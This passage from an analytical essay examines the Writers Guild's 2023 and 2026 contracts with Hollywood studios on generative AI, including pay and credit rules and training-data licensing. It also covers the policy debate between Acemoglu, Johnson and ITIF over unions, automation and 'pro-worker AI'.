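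Studios can also still use AI for work that they don't give a writer as the basis for a script, such as summarizing submissions, choosing which projects to develop or planning a budget. Some of these uses come close to writing. In its guide, the guild tells members to refuse when a company asks to transcribe a pitch meeting with AI, because a transcript amounts to unpaid written material.

Other kinds of writing fall outside the contract. The guild negotiates animation terms separately and has special agreements for video games, podcasts and informational programs. A company that wanted to replace writers with AI could start in these areas, where Article 72 does not apply, unless the separate agreements contain similar terms.

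### How much control the writers gained

Johnson, who had helped the writers during the strike, called the terms a "fantastic win for writers", The Guardian reported. He told the newspaper, "I'm hoping it will be a model for the rest of the economy." Acemoglu does not appear to have commented publicly on the signed terms.

The contract only partly meets the standard that Acemoglu and Johnson set in May 2023, that AI should remain a tool under workers' control. A writer needs the company's consent to use AI, and the company can refuse. A writer can decline to open ChatGPT, but the company can still generate a draft and instruct the writer to work from it, and a writer who objects can only turn down the job. Brookings therefore overstates writers' control when it describes the contract as leaving it "up to the writers whether and how they use" AI.

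Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, also overstates the writers' control when he reads the deal as giving each side a veto. His economic argument is more persuasive. Writers get "their paychecks as if the AI never existed", so they have no financial reason to oppose AI, and studios can refuse its use if they think a writer is being lazy. The two sides can then argue about whether AI helps the script without fighting over wages. The more both gain from AI, the more they will use it, which Gans considers a sign of a reasonably efficient bargain.

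This holds for one studio and one writer who already has the job, but it leaves out the writers neither of them still needs, like the four in the eight-episode series. Gans also thought that the strike "was really about other stuff all along". He may have been right, but that other stuff included staffing rules, which probably protect more television jobs from AI than Article 72 does.

Brookings calls the deal a victory that matters for all workers, partly because writers who feel safe about their pay and credit may experiment with AI and find good uses for it. This was a prediction, since Brookings interviewed writers between November 2023 and January 2024, too soon to see what they would do under the contract. As a reason for caution, it also cites a 2023 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which AI improved the work of less creative writers but did not measurably help those already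 highly creative. If that held for screenwriting, the freedom to use AI would be least useful to the experienced writers who dominate the guild, though the experiment used much weaker models than today's.

LRI Online, a consultancy that advises employers on labor relations, took the most skeptical view. Its *AI And The End Of The WGA Strike* (2023) argued that the AI terms protect studios as much as writers, and that the union didn't necessarily win them through negotiation. The first point is fair, because studios need a human author to secure copyright, and Article 72 lets them reject any use of AI that would put that copyright at risk.

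The second point is hard to accept. Brookings reports that the AMPTP rejected the guild's AI proposals, offered annual meetings instead and for months refused to discuss the subject, which US labor law allowed. Copyright also can't explain the pay rule. A studio that wanted a human author could have hired one at the $42,653 rewrite rate, and it is hard to see why it would volunteer $74,626 more.

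The writers therefore won strong protection for minimum pay and credit, but much weaker control over how studios use AI. The deal relies almost entirely on bargaining power, one of the two pillars in Acemoglu and Johnson's August article. It creates no new tasks for writers and provides no training in the new tools.

The contract also gives writers no say in which tools exist. TechFinitive points out that the guild made its deal with employers, not with the companies that build language models. The contract could influence those companies only through demand, by giving studios less reason to buy software that writes first drafts and more reason to buy software that writers find useful. Hollywood alone is too small a customer to change what they build. Many other industries would need similar terms, which is why Johnson's hope that the deal would become a model matters.

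## The 2026 renewal and whether other workers can win similar terms

The writers renewed their contract in 2026 without a strike. The guild and the AMPTP reached a deal after about three weeks of talks, and members ratified it on 24 April. The new contract runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030, a year longer than Hollywood's usual contracts. It keeps every AI term from 2023 and adds a requirement that a company notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the license, including any payment to writers.

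### A longer contract in return for health funding

Health insurance dominated the talks because the guild's health fund was losing money. Its reserves had shrunk by $122 million in two years, according to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*. Employers pay the fund a percentage of what each writer earns, so contributions fell when studios made fewer films and series. Costs had also risen 13% a year since 2019. By the WGA's figures, a writer had to earn nearly $190,000 a year for the contributions to cover the average cost of care, but anyone who earned at least $46,759 qualified for coverage.

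The companies agreed to raise their contributions from 13% of earnings to 16.75% by the second year, and to contribute on a larger share of high earners' pay. The guild expects the fund to gain at least $321 million over four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies. From 2027, single members of the main plan, who used to pay no premium, will pay at least $75 a month, and the earnings needed to qualify will rise to $53,773. The higher contribution rate alone would lower the break-even salary from $190,000 to about $147,000, but two more years of costs growing 13% a year would cancel that out.

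In return, the companies got a fourth year. They argued that longer contracts would give them the stability to approve more projects. TheWrap's *WGA, AMPTP Make Tentative Agreement Official* points out that Hollywood unions had kept to three-year contracts since the 1940s, which helped them respond to changes such as home video and streaming. The extra year is a risk for the guild because AI is changing faster than either of those did.

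The guild wanted a payment formula for when studios license writers' scripts to AI companies, but the AMPTP refused. People familiar with the talks told TheWrap that no studio was about to launch such a partnership, and that one between Disney and OpenAI had recently collapsed when OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator. The guild can now ask for payment when a license is signed, but the studio can refuse. The rule also seems not to cover studios that train models for their own use on scripts they already own.

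In 2023 the guild refused to postpone the AI question because it feared having to bargain later against established practice. It could now face that problem with licensing, because any deals studios sign before 2030 will set a going rate before the guild can bargain over a formula.

Most minimum fees rise by 1.5% in the first year and 3% in each of the next three. A new minimum of $57,500 applies to a "page-one" rewrite of a high-budget film, in which the writer replaces all or nearly all of an existing script. Article 72 already gave writers more than this for replacing an AI draft. The new fee helps those who replace a weak human script, or one whose origin is in dispute, but only if their contract calls the job a page-one rewrite. The guild also sought higher staffing minimums for streaming shows, but the required size of writers' rooms stayed the same. More series must now keep two writers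 on during production, however.

### The record since 2023

Outsiders can see little of how Article 72 works in practice. The guild's meetings with companies are confidential, and a studio's decision not to commission an AI draft leaves no trace. The WGA asks members to report any AI they come across at work, and its West branch has set up a committee to follow their experiences with it.

Most of the guild's public activity on AI has concerned training, which the 2023 contract left unresolved. In December 2024 it wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Sony, urging them to stop what it called AI theft of writers' work. Studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission, so the guild needs their help to enforce it. In October 2026 the guild joined two court briefs supporting The New York Times in its copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI. In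 one, Hollywood's unions argued that AI companies had trained models on their members' scripts and music without consent.

Writers have also lost work since 2023, but the evidence points more to a shrinking industry than to AI. The WGA blames "industry contraction" for job losses and for the growing number of writers who rely on credits from past earnings to keep their health coverage. TheWrap attributes the fall in employment to studios approving fewer projects. If AI were replacing writers directly, each show would probably have fewer writers, or more seasons would be written by one person. AI may still have eliminated some jobs, especially in early development work, where the effect would be hard to notice.

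The contract offers little protection against this kind of loss. Suppose a company makes 20 eight-episode series a year, each with the required five writers, and then cuts back to 12 series. Guaranteed jobs fall from 100 to 60 without the company breaking any rule. The 2023 deal may even have contributed to cutbacks by making each series more expensive, although a few writers' salaries are a small part of most streaming dramas' budgets.

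### One contract for a whole industry

The writers' contract works partly because it binds all the major studios. If only one studio had signed Article 72, its rivals could have kept paying the lower rewrite fee for work on AI scripts, and that studio would have had a strong reason to get rid of the rule or the union.

Most American unions face this problem, as Acemoglu told Zickuhr about a month before *Power and Progress* came out. He said that US labor law, at least as courts and officials interpret it, ties bargaining to a single workplace. A workplace that gets rid of its union then gains a cost advantage over others, including those of the same company. This makes managers more hostile, and the union concentrates on its own members' wages because it has little influence over anything else. American Compass, a conservative think tank, says that as a result, unionized companies avoid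 bargaining over new technology for fear of falling behind their competitors, and many unions come to oppose the technology by reflex.

Acemoglu prefers sectoral bargaining, which covers a whole industry, as in the Nordic countries. Coffee shop workers would have a union that bargained with Starbucks, Dunkin' and Peet's together, instead of organizing one Starbucks shop at a time. He considers it most important that such a union also have a say when companies choose technology.

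The law is less rigid than Acemoglu's account suggests. Several employers may bargain jointly with a union if they all agree to, as the AMPTP's members do. But employers can refuse, and a coffee chain with few unionized shops has little reason to agree. The writers' contract is also narrower than a Nordic one, since it covers a single occupation and only the companies that have signed it.

Actors have since made a similar deal. Members of their union, SAG-AFTRA, ratified a four-year contract on 4 June 2026, with more than 90% of votes in favor on a turnout of about 19%. Dalton (2026) reports in *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* that union leaders say it protects against AI-created synthetic actors. Here, too, the studios asked for the fourth year, and the union agreed only after they made it worthwhile, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced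 Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). But the actors bargain with the same employers and also went on strike in 2023, so their contract is little evidence of whether workers outside Hollywood can win similar terms.

Few of those workers have a union. By the federal government's count, about one in ten American employees belongs to one, and in private companies only about 6% do.

Even a strong union elsewhere would find Article 72 hard to copy, because it depends on Hollywood's separate fees for first drafts and rewrites. Call center agents, for example, are paid by the hour. If software answers half the calls, their hourly wage can stay the same while half of them lose their jobs. Their union would need something closer to the staffing rules for writers' rooms, which employers have more reason to resist. The duties to disclose AI use and to meet the union about it would be easier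 to copy, but they are the weakest parts of the writers' deal.

### What Acemoglu and Johnson asked of government

Acemoglu and Johnson have given governments a good deal of advice since the summer of 2023, but little of it would help other workers win a contract like the writers'. They and David Autor, another MIT economist, revised a policy memo on 19 September 2023, eight days before the strike ended. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2023), in *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?*, set out five federal priorities:

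- equal tax rates on employing workers and on owning equipment or algorithms
- limits on workplace surveillance
- more funding for research into technology that complements people
- a center of AI expertise within the government
- expert advice on which AI tools public education and health care programs should adopt

The memo mentions worker voice in its discussion of surveillance, as something that "could also be helpful". It proposes no change to union law, although it says that some managers prefer machines because "they certainly don't join unions".

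In October, Acemoglu and Johnson warned in *Choosing AI's Impact on the Future of Work* that AI threatened many jobs besides those of writers and actors, including clerical work and regulatory compliance. In December, their *Rebalancing AI* listed "labor voice" among five steps for governments. The only measure it proposed under that heading was to restrict untested AI in areas such as hiring, firing and monitoring.

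Acemoglu also gave the Senate two written statements in November. Acemoglu (2023), in *Written Comments for AI Workforce Forum*, recommended research funding, tax reform, property rights over data and limits on surveillance, and did not mention unions. Six days later, Acemoglu (2023), in *Written Testimony*, added a tax on digital advertising and stronger antitrust enforcement. He mentioned unions there only when describing how British workers eventually gained from the Industrial Revolution.

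Acemoglu makes the same historical argument in *History Already Tells Us the Future of AI* and says today's challenge is basically the same. If legal unions mattered so much in Britain, it is odd that his proposals for the United States don't include changes to union law. He may have thought Congress was more likely to change taxes than labor law, or he may still have been unsure what kind of union should replace the old one.

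The balance had changed little by February 2026. Worker voice is one of nine policy directions in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026), but it gets a single paragraph, in which unions mainly press governments for protective rules. The three economists use the 2023 strike to make a point about expertise rather than worker voice. Screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but resisted AI because it threatened to turn their skill at crafting stories into a cheap commodity.

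Another of the nine proposals, closer to what the guild wants, calls for laws that give workers more control over how their expertise and creative work are used to train AI. Acemoglu and Johnson complained in the Los Angeles Times in May 2023 that companies were training algorithms on people's data without proper permission. Such a law might get writers the licensing payments that the studios refused them, although much would depend on whether it gave the rights to the writers or to the studios that own their scripts.

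The 2026 paper also contains a good argument for discussing worker voice in more than one paragraph. Acemoglu and colleagues compare two apps. Empowerment Companion guides cleaners with disabilities through their tasks and is meant to make them more independent. Amazon Flex, which Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers, reduces their independence. The three economists guess that the technology is much the same and that the difference lies in the intention behind it. They also wonder whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use the first app the way Amazon uses the second. Research grants can't prevent that, because the people who control the software decide how to use it. A union contract is one of the few ways for workers to influence those decisions.

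The same example shows why the term "pro-worker AI" is hard to apply. The paper defines it as AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, Gans objected that he still didn't know what the term meant after reading the paper. If an employer's use of a tool determines whether it is pro-worker, a government agency can't reliably tell in advance which tools deserve funding.

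### Would favoring complements slow growth?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), whose president had criticized the writers' deal, objects to steering AI away from automation. ITIF's *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With in the US Senate AI Insight* (2023) responds to speakers at the forum for which Acemoglu wrote his first statement. ITIF argues that if Americans had always insisted that machines complement workers, the country would still have elevator operators and telephone operators. It says automation lowers costs, which raises wages and reduces prices, so people buy more and jobs are created elsewhere. On this view, a policy that discourages automation hurts the workers it is supposed to help.

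ITIF also doubts that automation causes inequality. Inequality fell in the 1950s and 1960s, when automation was raising productivity quickly, and rose after 1980, when productivity grew less than half as fast.

Acemoglu and colleagues reply to this kind of objection without naming ITIF. They say there is nothing fundamentally wrong with automation, but that doing existing tasks a little more cheaply is "somewhat overrated" as a source of progress. People remember Ford for a new product that changed their lives, and there were no car mechanics or television actors until inventions created a need for them. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. In his testimony, Acemoglu had also attributed the postwar pattern to the new tasks that accompanied automation until about 1980.

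This explanation fits ITIF's facts at least as well as ITIF's own. It doesn't prove that governments can bring the new tasks back, or that the economy would grow faster if they tried. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge there are no authoritative estimates of how much AI investment goes into automation. One of their examples of a pro-worker tool is Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians and engineers, which has reportedly halved the time engineers spend on maintenance reports. They have no data on its effect on wages, and a tool that halves the time a job takes could also halve the number of people needed to do it.

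They also argue that AI is better suited to advising experts than to replacing them, because an adviser can be useful without always being right. This argument was more persuasive when models made more mistakes, and it will weaken as they become more reliable.

The two sides also disagree about taxes. In his forum statement, Acemoglu repeated his estimate that taxes fall far more heavily on labor than on machines. ITIF replies that companies can deduct wages and training immediately but must spread the deduction for machinery over several years. This doesn't refute Acemoglu's estimate, because it concerns only the timing of one deduction, under rules that Congress often changes, while his figures also include the taxes that workers and owners pay.

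Acemoglu and Johnson have not proposed a rule that AI may only complement workers, and neither their tax plan nor the writers' contract forbids automation. ITIF's objection would be strong against such a rule. Article 72 costs the economy little if it only stops a studio from paying less for the same work. The objection applies more to the staffing rules, because they can require a studio to employ writers it no longer needs.

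ITIF and Acemoglu are closer on unions than on taxes. ITIF says that consulting workers can make AI more effective, and it admires Swedish unions. One Swedish union leader told ITIF that the unions fear old technology, not new technology. But Swedish unions bargain across whole industries, as Acemoglu wants American unions to do. They also don't have to bargain for basic health insurance, on which the American writers used much of their leverage in 2026.
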